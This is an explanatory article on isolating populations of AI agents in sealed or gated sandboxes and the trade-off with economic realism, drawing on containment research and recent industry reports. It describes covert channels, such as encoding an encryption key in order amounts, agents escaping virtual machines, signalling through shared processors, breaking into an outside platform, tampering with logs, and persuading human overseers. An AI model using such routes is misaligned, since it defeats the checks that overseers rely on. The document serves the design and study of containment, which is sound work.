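# Sandboxing populations of AI agents: sealed and gated virtual environments, and what isolation costs in economic realism

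## What isolating a population of AI agents involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or sending messages. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and researchers study such groups in virtual environments, where the agents can trade, cooperate and fail before they get access to real money. Such an environment is called a sandbox, a bounded, monitored space that limits what the agents inside can reach and change. Tighter limits better protect people outside the sandbox, but they also remove live prices, paying customers and real bills, which reduces economic realism. Economic realism is how closely the prices, counterparties, incentives and consequences in a sandbox match those of a real economy.

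### Agents and sandboxes

Most current agents combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software around it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software first assembles a prompt from the task, the earlier messages and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call, such as an instruction to search a catalogue or send an email. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same cycle as planning,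 acting and observing. The cycle allows an agent to register that one approach has failed and try another.

The model only emits text, so an operator can control its effects by controlling where and how the tool calls run. In the testing software built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the program that communicates with the model runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can run code), host (whether a process can break out into the machine underneath), and network (which external systems the model can contact).

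In computer security, a sandbox restricts the permissions of an untrusted program. AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials, so a reader may not know what a given "sandbox" contains. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as having explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture, so a locked machine that records nothing would not qualify.

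### Why a group needs its own boundary

A single agent is usually isolated in a container, a packaged environment that shares the host's operating system but has its own view of files and processes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that receive a separate snapshot of the files, limits on network access and a quota of computing resources for each task, so that one run cannot contaminate another.

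Such complete separation would defeat the purpose of studying an agent population, which is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another by trading, messaging or competing. Agents that cannot reach each other cannot form a market, for example. They also need shared services, which someone has to build and isolate too. In the simulated company in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), 11 agents in six departments share eight services, including email, human resources and code management. Each agent has its own memory and its own identity token for each service, and the servers reject calls without a valid token. The environment creates fresh databases with known contents before every task.

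Reid and colleagues call any channel through which one agent affects another a "link", and the shared medium that carries links, such as a network or a file system, a "substrate". They argue that the failures of a system of linked agents cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group.

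Some links between agents are unplanned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) audited public test set-ups and found that agents in separate containers may still share a network, a writable service or a workspace. In early, unsandboxed runs for *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents came across parallel runs of the same experiment by accident and began interacting with them. The researchers then gave each agent its own view of the files and a network connection only to its own simulated world. Other links are deliberate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that an unnamed AI laboratory operates a product in which parallel agents in independent sandboxes share findings and code. Whether a message between two agents is a breach therefore depends on the system, and can be determined only from an explicit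 list of permitted links.

A second boundary around the whole group lets the agents deal freely with one another while the operator restricts their dealings with everyone else. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose this arrangement, with a local sandbox for each agent inside the wider sandbox of the market. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test of agents that work for different people, has a similar internal structure. Each user has a private workspace, and all traffic between agents passes through one gateway, which records it. A gateway is a service on a boundary that checks each request and passes, changes or refuses it.

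### What crosses the boundary

A channel is any route by which data, money, code or instructions cross the sandbox boundary. An operator can close most channels, but the drawbacks differ for each.

Trading agents need incoming data, such as prices, news, catalogues and web pages. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) streams live market data into its trading environment, whereas *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents forecast world events, blocks the live web and serves only news articles dated up to the simulated day. Without live data, the simulated world stops at the date its data were copied. Copied data can also become less useful for testing as new models are trained. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, replays the market of 2025 partly because models whose training data end earlier are less likely to have seen those prices. Later models may well have seen them and could trade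 profitably from memory. Incoming data can also include information the operator never meant to supply. AISI closed all external network access for one agent, apart from internal proxies to language models, but the agent still identified the institute by name from references in the domain names in its network configuration and security certificates.

Outgoing network requests carry orders to suppliers, search queries and calls to other services. Even a request to read a page can send out text that the agent composed, in the address or the search terms. Operators often restrict these requests with an allowlist, a list of the only outside services the sandbox may contact. According to *Airlock* (2026), Nvidia's OpenShell goes further by giving each agent a supervisor program that checks every outgoing request against the operator's policies before opening the real connection. If no request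 can leave, the agents deal only with each other and never with outside suppliers who have their own plans.

Code and software packages enter the environment when an agent installs a library or a "skill", a set of instructions, sometimes bundled with programs, that extends what the agent can do. Pirch and colleagues report that over a million skills are available for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and related agents. They also report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Agents that can't install code or skills have only the tools installed for them beforehand, so a test may understate what the same agents could do after release.

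If no money can move between the sandbox and the outside economy, nobody outside loses money on a bad trade, but the prices inside no longer measure what people would give up to get something. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the rest of the economy from rapid trading between agents, though it would still need some connection to existing markets. Each exchange of agent currency for dollars moves money across the boundary again, so losses inside the sandbox can reach people outside.

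Messages to people include emails, chat posts and requests for approval. Agents use them to find real customers, but can also use them to mislead or pester those customers. The person who approves an agent's payments receives messages too, and Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate such reviewers. When operators close this channel, they have to replace the customers with programs.

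Credentials (passwords, access keys and tokens) differ from the other channels because they give an agent authority. An agent with the key to a real account can act wherever the key works, perhaps in places the sandbox's designer never considered. OpenClaw-style agents need such keys, along with account logins and local files, to be useful to their owners. An agent without them can practise only on dummy accounts. As a compromise, OpenShell's supervisor supplies the credentials on the agent's behalf.

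The remaining channel is the researchers, who read the logs, copy out a pricing strategy, or install code that the agents wrote. An operator who blocked access to the results would have no reason to run the experiment, and would lose the evidence that Singh and colleagues treat as part of what makes something a sandbox. Operators can at most inspect what leaves and delay its use.

Nearly every opening on this list makes the sandbox more useful but also gives failures a way to spread outside it. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict the leakage problem.

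### Network isolation and economic insulation

Isolating a population of AI agents can mean network isolation, which limits what the agents' machines can contact, or economic insulation, which keeps gains, losses and prices inside the environment from affecting people outside it. An operator can arrange the two separately.

Restricting what agents can do technically does not determine whether their trades have real economic effects. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees in channels of the office chat service Slack, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal without human intervention. Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, two of which used the same model for every agent. Employees exchanged the goods traded in one of these two, completing 186 deals worth just over $4,000, while the other was only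 for study. The agents could take the same kinds of action in both, but people had promised to honour the trades in only one. Anthropic does not describe what else the agents could contact, so the example shows tightly restricted actions but does not establish that the network was sealed.

DeepFund, an investment framework described in *When Agents Trade* (2025), illustrates the reverse combination by feeding live data streams into simulated decisions. As long as the decisions stay simulated, no investor gains or loses money from what the agents choose. But an agent with a simulated budget could still cause other kinds of harm, such as damaging a server, if it had internet access.

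Permeability is the extent to which events inside a sandbox can affect the outside, and events outside can affect the sandbox. Contagion is the more specific danger that a failure in the agent economy will spread to the human one.

### The options between sealed and open

Designers can combine the channels in a great many ways, but five positions cover most of the range.

| Option | What crosses the boundary | Example or nearest case | Main sacrifice |
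|---|---|---|---|
| Physically disconnected | Only what people carry in and out | A market and its models on machines with no network link | Live events, outside counterparties, remotely hosted models |
| Offline with copied data | No live data; sometimes a link to a hosted model | *FutureSim* | Anything newer than the copy |
| Gated inputs only | Selected live data, inward | DeepFund, in *When Agents Trade* | Any response from real counterparties |
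| Gated inputs and outputs | Listed requests, payments and messages, within limits | OpenShell, in *Airlock* | Speed, and whatever the rules refuse |
| Open | Whatever the agents' tools and accounts allow | OpenClaw, in Pirch and colleagues | Protection |

The first row describes an air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside. A sealed sandbox, which some researchers call impermeable, has no live channel of any kind between the agents and the outside. The second row counts as sealed only if the model also runs inside the boundary. *FutureSim* limits its agents' outside connection to the companies that host the models, but each call sends out whatever text the agent has accumulated and brings back its next step.

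The third and fourth rows are gated, or semi-permeable, sandboxes, in which the operator lists and monitors every input and output channel and subjects it to approval or limits. For "inputs only", the operator has to choose the data and push them in, because an agent that fetches its own data sends out requests.

### A market for office supplies

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 agents trade paper, toner and desk chairs. Half buy for firms and half sell for suppliers. All figures in this example are assumed for illustration.

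In the sealed version, the agents and their models run on machines disconnected from outside networks. The price list is a copy from last year, and a ledger tracks payments in play money. Researchers can watch whether the sellers settle on a common high price or the buyers start to hoard. If toner doubles in price, no real firm pays more. But the simulation also lacks unexpected events from outside, such as a paper mill closing, and real customers who call about missing chairs.

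The gated version admits wholesale prices once an hour and allows orders to 20 approved suppliers. The gateway holds the payment credentials, passes any order up to $200 and refers larger ones to a person. That limit is cautious for one agent, but if all 500 buyers order $200 worth of toner on the same morning, they spend $100,000 without exceeding the limit on any order, so the gateway also needs a ceiling on the group's total. The work of human review also grows with the number of agents. If each buyer proposes one large order an hour and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, one hour of trading produces almost 17 hours of checking.

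In the open version, the agents have company cards, email accounts and access to the whole web. They can find suppliers that no researcher thought to list, haggle with human sales staff and install new software. Each firm governs its own agents, and no single operator can halt all 1,000 at once. If a false report of a toner shortage spreads among the buyers, they can cause a real shortage, and a school that has never used an AI agent may be unable to buy toner.

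## Theory: how much isolation is possible, and how much is useful

Before AI agents existed, computer scientists asked how completely they could isolate ordinary business software. AI researchers later asked the same question about hypothetical machines far more capable than people. Both groups mainly wanted to know how much isolation is possible. Since 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind have been asking how much isolation an economy of agents can have and still be worth running.

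### Confining a program that may leak

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can fairly easily stop the program from opening his other files. It is harder to stop it from sending its owner the data he gave it, which Lampson called the confinement problem. He noted that a customer who gets a wrong answer at least has the answer as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

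The program can leak data in obvious ways, by storing it in a file that its owner reads later or by sending the owner a message, and the operating system can block both. Other leaks use things that the customer can't simply forbid. For instance, the owner must see a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount charged. The program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, a pattern that another program on the same machine can read from changes in speed. Lampson called a route like this, which nobody meant to carry information, a covert channel.

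Barring a confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system, would stop every leak, but Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical. He proposed that the customer trust the core of the operating system, confine every program he does not trust, and decide in advance what a confined program may put into each channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could only accept or refuse the job. The operating system would disguise the load on the machine by slowing the program down or adding dummy disk operations. Because this may take a lot of computing resources, Lampson also offered a less demanding option: tolerate some leakage and limit how much data the covert channels can carry.

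These rules work on any program because they control its channels, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. Lampson accepted that some useful programs would stop working under them. The main weakness is that an operator cannot limit a channel nobody has noticed, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

In an agent market, orders can leak information as the bill can in Lampson's example. The gated version of the office-supplies market lets an agent order up to $200 of goods without review. Counted in cents, the order amount has 20,000 possible values, so it can carry just over 14 bits of information, a bit being one yes-or-no choice. An agent could therefore send a 256-bit encryption key to an accomplice among the approved suppliers in 18 orders, or in 34 if the gateway accepts only whole-dollar amounts. A gated market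 can limit this kind of leakage, but eliminating it would require Lampson's stricter rule, under which the operator would fix every amount in advance and leave the agents nothing to decide.

### Containing an AI that people talk to

The program in Lampson's problem needed an outside accomplice, and a sufficiently capable AI might recruit one by persuading the people who run it. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, which they call an Oracle AI. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Its answers are a channel to the outside, since people read them and may act on them.

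*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) expands a 2016 paper into a list of what a container for advanced AI would need. It cites informal role-plays, started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Babcock and his colleagues see these as a reason to think the human side of containment is hard, although a game between two people is weak evidence about real systems.

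Babcock and colleagues treat containment as a way to test a system that may be unsafe, not as a long-term answer to the danger. Containment therefore has to protect the test as well as the outside world. Disconnecting the machines from the internet does not stop an AI from tampering with the monitoring software, falsifying results or altering the hardware so that its changes outlast the test. In an agent market, fully sealed agents could still corrupt the ledger where researchers read the prices. Babcock and colleagues also found that a critical vulnerability had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at. They recommend several dissimilar layers of protection, with alarms that let the developers shut the system down if one layer fails.

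Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they hinder research. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines and firewalls. Medium containment hinders research modestly, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment should hold even a superintelligent system, and one version limits its output to a small number of yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expected researchers in a competitive field to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They also feared that a researcher would break an important safeguard to get around a limitation.

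Agents in a heavily contained market could still haggle with one another as freely as before if the restriction applied only at the outer boundary. Researchers could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average price of toner had passed $40, and would learn one bit from each answer. That might be enough to detect price-fixing but not to find out how the sellers arrived at it.

Researchers control everything a contained AI learns from, so they can withhold books on psychology and details of its container. But an AI meant to learn what people value needs information about their preferences, and Babcock and colleagues point out that this information would also help it manipulate them. Selling agents present much the same problem, because knowing what customers want also helps a seller take advantage of them.

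### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people, is impossible in principle. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof, published in the 1930s, that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish (halt) or run for ever.

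1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, the checker always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then executes an instruction that does harm people.
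3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T halts. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer to the question about harm is now also the answer to the question of whether T halts: Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

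Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and takes in data as complex as the state of the world. Checking the superintelligence is then as hard as checking every possible program.

Their definition of containment is stricter than the everyday one. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed box that never lets the machine act fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The proof therefore shows that no gate can stop every harmful program and pass every harmless one, but it does not show that sealed boxes leak. An operator can still build a gate that refuses when in doubt, though it will block some harmless transactions.

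The proof is also limited because it concerns arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepts the core of the argument, which it traces to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. But engineers are interested in particular programs, and some of these are predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also rejects the assumption that the AI would execute arbitrary programs, since developers could build one that does not. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

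Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. In their published version, they allow for approximate checkers, whose error rate could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero. In their first draft (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), they called containment impossible without the word "total" and did not mention approximate solutions.

For language-model agents, CSER's reply is logically right but not especially reassuring. Its examples of predictable software are programs that engineers wrote and can read. A language model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can tell from its code what it will do. CSER admits that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. An agent that writes and runs its own code also comes close to the assumption that CSER rejects, since it can run any program that fits within its time and memory. No theorem rules out a safety proof for such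 an agent, but that does not mean we can produce one.

The operator of a sandbox has an easier task, because the gateway doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. A few lines of ordinary code can always check whether an order is for less than $200 and goes to an approved supplier. Engineers can focus on verifying the gateway, which they wrote, and leave the agent unverified, much as Lampson's customer trusted the operating system and confined the rest. The gateway still can't determine whether a permitted order will do harm.

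### Simulations that reveal little about the outside

Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping an AI in a virtual environment with as few clues as possible about the outside world. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, proposes developing AI this way. Agents would live from the start in "simboxes", simulated worlds with little technology, perhaps fantasy worlds with magic instead, and would never acquire the concept of a computer or a simulation. Very little information would leave the simbox, perhaps only a test score for agents whose benefits are small relative to their risks.

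The argument for safety is that an agent's abilities depend on what it has learned. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might become a philosopher but could not build a computer virus. Another reason the essay gives for hiding the outside world is that an agent that knows it is in a test may behave well to pass. Religion could also spoil the results, since an agent that expects judgement after death has a selfish reason to be kind. The designers would have to invent belief systems that do not reward kindness in an afterlife.

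A reply on the same forum argues that such tests are worth running but insufficient, because the same code might behave well in the simulation and dangerously once it has access to the real world. Humans pose a particular problem. An agent tested without them would first meet them after release, but including them would bring outside knowledge into the simulation, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. Supporters of the proposal answer that a wide enough range of simulated worlds would teach agents to serve the aims of whomever they meet. Neither side offers an experiment that could settle the matter, and passing a test in one environment is weak evidence about another unless we know which differences between them matter.

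The proposal is a poor fit for today's agent populations. Language models learn from text that describes computers, sandboxes and software tests, and the essay itself advises against putting a superhuman agent that has absorbed much of the internet into a simbox. Developers could train new models on filtered text instead. But a model that had never encountered an invoice or a bankruptcy would be an unrealistic buyer, and its behaviour would be of little help in predicting how a real market of agents would work.

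### Agent economies by origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., September 2025) considers an economy of AI agents rather than a single contained AI. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade, and classifies such economies by their origin (intentional or spontaneous) and their permeability.

| Origin | Impermeable | Permeable |
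|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A closed market built for experiments | A planned market with chosen links to the human economy |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that simply take part in the existing economy |

Tomašev and colleagues believe that the world is heading for a spontaneous and permeable agent economy. They acknowledge that such an economy, if fully permeable, is hardly a sandbox, but they keep the term so that they can compare the default outcome with alternatives that someone might design.

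They also write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", in a discussion of special currencies for agents. Such currencies would have to connect with existing markets because agents will also deal with people and traditional businesses. The remark is true almost by definition of an economy meant to supply people with goods and services, but not of an experiment. Researchers can learn from a closed market how sellers come to fix prices, even if no goods are delivered. The same paper allows for this kind of use, since it suggests that agents in some higher-risk sectors may need testing in an impermeable sandbox first.

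*On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof simulated world is "impossible, or at least pointless". Chalmers was talking about information. If none gets out, nobody can observe what happens inside. A test market whose only output is the researchers' own records avoids both objections, but only because it is not perfectly sealed.

The most original claim in *Virtual Agent Economies* is that permeability results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Suppose 50 firms agree that their purchasing agents will pay one another only in a special currency. A firm that quietly lets its agents use dollars as well can deal with more suppliers, and the others lose business until they do the same. The barrier disappears because each firm makes a sensible decision for itself. Tomašev and colleagues think this collective action problem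 makes an impermeable economy hard to create on purpose.

The claim applies when several organisations run agents that can reach each other, but not in a laboratory, where one operator owns the machines and can close every known channel. Lessons from a laboratory market may therefore fail to carry over to a real one, even if the agents are identical, because nobody in the real market has the authority to close the channels.

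### The leakage problem and defence in layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by most of the same researchers, gives a reason to isolate a population even when none of its members is especially capable. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, and a third run the analysis, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. A developer who tested each agent in a patchwork separately might not notice what the group could do.

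They want the market for such agents to operate apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They think full insulation would protect robustly against dangerous capabilities getting out and against an emergent AGI manipulating the outside world. But it "limits economic realism", so they prefer a gated sandbox. A gated sandbox raises the leakage problem, because any channel through which the agents' work affects the real world might also let a dangerous capability out or form part of a chain of failures.

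The paper describes the conflict but contains no experiment and no rule for deciding which channels are worth their risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing different market designs, starting with narrow, controllable uses. They also recommend that people verify consequential outputs, although they have doubts about human reviewers.

Besides the outer boundary, they propose a local sandbox around each agent, which would let it deal with the wider market only after it had passed local safety checks. Citing Alfonseca and colleagues, they accept that strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable. Inside the market, firewalls would separate sub-markets. For instance, an agent that sells code execution could not directly call one that sells access to data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. A failure in one sub-market would then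 have fewer ways to spread to others.

Circuit breakers would automatically slow or stop trading when warning signs appear, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking over a scarce resource. A mild response might raise the cost of each transaction or limit how often certain agents can act. A severe one would stop all non-essential activity until somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

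Tomašev and colleagues say that such layers work well together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of three layers misses one harmful action in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through. They also note that agents may be copies of a single model, which would help them coordinate. A message that fools one agent would then be more likely to fool the rest, including any AI system that an operator uses as a monitor.

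Some failures involve no forbidden messages. Research cited by Tomašev and colleagues has found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. A local sandbox or message filter would not detect this, because each individual price is legitimate. Detecting the pattern requires monitoring prices across the whole market.

Safety checks also take time and money, so a cautious agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more, though they admit the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Babcock and colleagues worried about much the same pressure among researchers, but in a market it would constantly affect every firm that runs an agent.

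Despite these difficulties, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a population of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because an operator can record and restrict dealings between agents, while the reasoning inside one system is opaque. This advantage holds for dealings the operator can see and interpret, but a visible transaction can still carry a hidden message, as in Lampson's example of the encoded bill.

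### What a currency cap limits

An operator could gate money in particular by giving agents their own currency. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which it can spend on its user's next request. Many such payments never need to be converted to dollars, so an operator could restrict conversion without stopping trade.

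Suppose that the agents in the office-supplies market trade in credits, which the operator hands out free. A single exchange offers the only way to turn credits into dollars. It pays out at most $50,000 a day to the whole population, and the operator can halt trading within two days of a failure. All these figures are assumed. Then

maximum direct loss = daily cap × days until the halt = $50,000 × 2 = $100,000.

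If a faulty agent created a billion credits, the exchange would still pay out no more than the cap, even if nobody knew what had gone wrong.

The cap should apply to the population as a whole and cover any period of 24 hours. If it applied to each of the 1,000 agents separately, the population could withdraw $50 million a day. If it applied to calendar days, a failure lasting from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday could use up three daily allowances and cost $150,000. The operator must also prevent outsiders from buying credits. Otherwise, people who had paid $2 million for them could lose it all when the market failed, even if the exchange never paid out a dollar.

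The cap also covers only the money that passes through the exchange, and some harms have no fixed relation to that amount. The 34 whole-dollar orders that could carry an encryption key cost at most $6,800 in total, well within a single day's allowance, but whatever the key protects may be worth far more. An agent with a password to a supplier's stock system could delete the records without paying anybody.

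The agents' prices can also cause losses outside their market. If human sellers copy a $5 increase in the agents' price for toner, buyers of 100,000 cartridges pay an extra $500,000. That is five times the supposed maximum, even though no credits have been converted to dollars. To limit such losses, the operator would need separate controls on what information leaves the market, which actions the agents can take and who can see their prices.

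### The flash crash as a case of contagion

In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices on US exchanges collapsed and largely recovered within a single afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the crash in *Virtual Agent Economies*, where they say that automated trading algorithms are thought to have triggered it. They warn that fast feedback between connected algorithms can produce unforeseen, catastrophic behaviour. A similar crash in an unplanned, permeable agent economy could spread to the real economy.

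The comparison shows how quickly automated traders can do damage, but it is less useful for understanding contagion. The algorithms of 2010 traded real shares in the same market as everyone else, so there was no boundary for the failure to cross. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a separate currency or a gateway would have contained the damage.

A failure among AI agents has more ways to spread than one among trading algorithms, because an agent may send emails, run code or persuade a person as well as place and cancel orders. But an agent that calls a large language model before each step usually takes longer to act than a trading algorithm, which responds in fractions of a second. A crash among such agents might therefore give people more time to react, unless the agents had written fast trading programs and left them running.

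The analogy does support using circuit breakers that act without waiting for a person. If 1,000 agents each trade once every ten seconds, the market handles 100 trades a second. A breaker that takes 30 seconds to respond would let through 3,000 trades, while the two-day delay in the currency example would let through more than 17 million.

Halting trading does not necessarily stop everything the agents have started. One agent may have delegated part of its task to another, which keeps working after the first has stopped. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, therefore calls for the sandbox to track every delegated process, so that an order to stop reaches all of them.

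## Engineering: how sealed and gated boundaries are built and what they cost

A gateway can control a population of agents only if the agents cannot go around it or change its rules. Engineers keep agents away from the controls in several ways, from restricting a single program to running everything on computers with no outside connection. With the stronger methods, agents share less with the outside, but these methods cost more and slow researchers down.

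### From restricted programs to disconnected computers

The lightest method is to restrict a running program (a process). Whenever the program tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system checks whether that is allowed. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the company does this for Codex, its coding agent. By default, the commands that Codex runs can change files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but they have no network access. OpenAI allows such broad reading because programming tools depend on files scattered across the machine, and it accepts that a file containing access keys may also be readable. The lack of network access stops the agent from uploading those keys, but also from downloading software libraries. The agent works in the user's existing set-up, so nobody has to recreate that set-up elsewhere. However, it still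 shares the operating system and the disk with the user's other programs, which may later use files it has changed.

Containers keep the agents' files and processes apart but share the machine's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. They start quickly and need little memory, which makes them attractive for a market of 1,000 agents. But a flaw in the kernel can expose every agent on the machine. *Airlock* also notes that models in tests could escape poorly configured containers.

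A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. It runs its own kernel and needs memory for its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among the virtual machines, which still share the hypervisor, the processor and the memory chips. When OpenAI told teams of its own agents to attack its training environment, some got out of their virtual machines and others exchanged messages through the processor they shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Lampson had described leaks of this kind in 1973. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* adds that in most of the communication tests the researchers had pointed the agents towards a possible channel or supplied a method. The tests therefore show that such channels exist but are weaker evidence that an agent would find one unaided.

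Agents on separate physical computers do not share a processor or memory, but they may still share network equipment, storage and the accounts of the staff who run the machines. Giving each of 1,000 agents its own computer would be expensive, so an operator might give the whole market its own cluster of computers and use virtual machines to separate the agents within it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar combination of layers, in which sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the computer underneath, and network barriers cut the entire cluster off from the internet.

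The two sides of an air gap still share the people who go in and out, the storage devices they carry, and any flaws that the hardware and software had on arrival. Remote access is a connection too, so researchers have to go to the computers. If the market runs on a few machines in a university laboratory, they may only have to walk down the corridor. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that a large AI developer would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. Adler doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training requires many different tools and that thousands of researchers build, change and test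 the environments.

OpenAI tightened its isolation rules in August 2026, after agents it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output might compromise. The network controls are meant to stop an agent that takes over one workload or supporting service from reaching the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also set out to remove vulnerable shared services and reduce standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The strictest rules applied to Astra, then an unreleased model, and to all work related to hacking.

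OpenAI gave no figure for these changes but admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August, waiting for staff to move them to the new environments. Safety research was to be moved first. ynet reports that after another failure in September, OpenAI added two separate blocks and said that either would have prevented the failure. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this layered design, which works only to the extent that the two blocks do not share a weakness.

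### Keeping a sealed sandbox supplied

Agents with no live connection to the outside can use only the material supplied to them. By October 2026, OpenAI was training its most capable models this way, in what it calls an "offline world". *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents these offline environments as part of a new approach to containment. They contain a large collection of stored web pages and a search index, so agents can practise searching and browsing without visiting live sites. According to Engadget, OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

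Stored web pages are not enough to simulate a market. A copied shop page can display a price, but it cannot take an order, because the program that checks the stock and charges the card runs on the shop's own server. The sandbox's developers have to write a substitute shop and decide how its stock and prices respond when 500 agents order the same product. The agents may then learn mostly how the substitute behaves, and little about the real shop.

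Agents that write code also try to download software packages. In a sealed sandbox, the operator keeps an internal copy of the package catalogue. Packages usually depend on other packages, often in particular versions, so copying one may mean copying dozens. If the operator copies the entire catalogue, the copy will include any malicious packages in it. If the operator copies only selected packages, agents will fail at some tasks because a package is missing, and a researcher may mistake these failures for a lack of ability.

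Every copy goes out of date. Suppose staff refresh the price list once a week and need two days to check each new copy. The prices are two days old when they arrive and nine days old just before the next delivery, or five and a half days on average. That delay may be acceptable for the price of desk chairs but not for share prices. Security updates are delayed in the same way, so a sealed sandbox can run software with publicly known flaws for longer than a connected computer would. Outsiders can't exploit those flaws over a network, but the agents inside might use them to tamper with the records, as Babcock and colleagues feared.

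Researchers have to take results out of the environment, and the logs can be too long for a person to read. If 1,000 agents each take 20 actions an hour, the log grows by 480,000 entries a day. A person who spent one second on each would need more than 133 hours to read a single day's log. Researchers can instead search the full log on a computer inside the boundary and take out only the tables they need. Tables of prices in a fixed format leave little room for hidden messages, far less than free text or code written by the agents.

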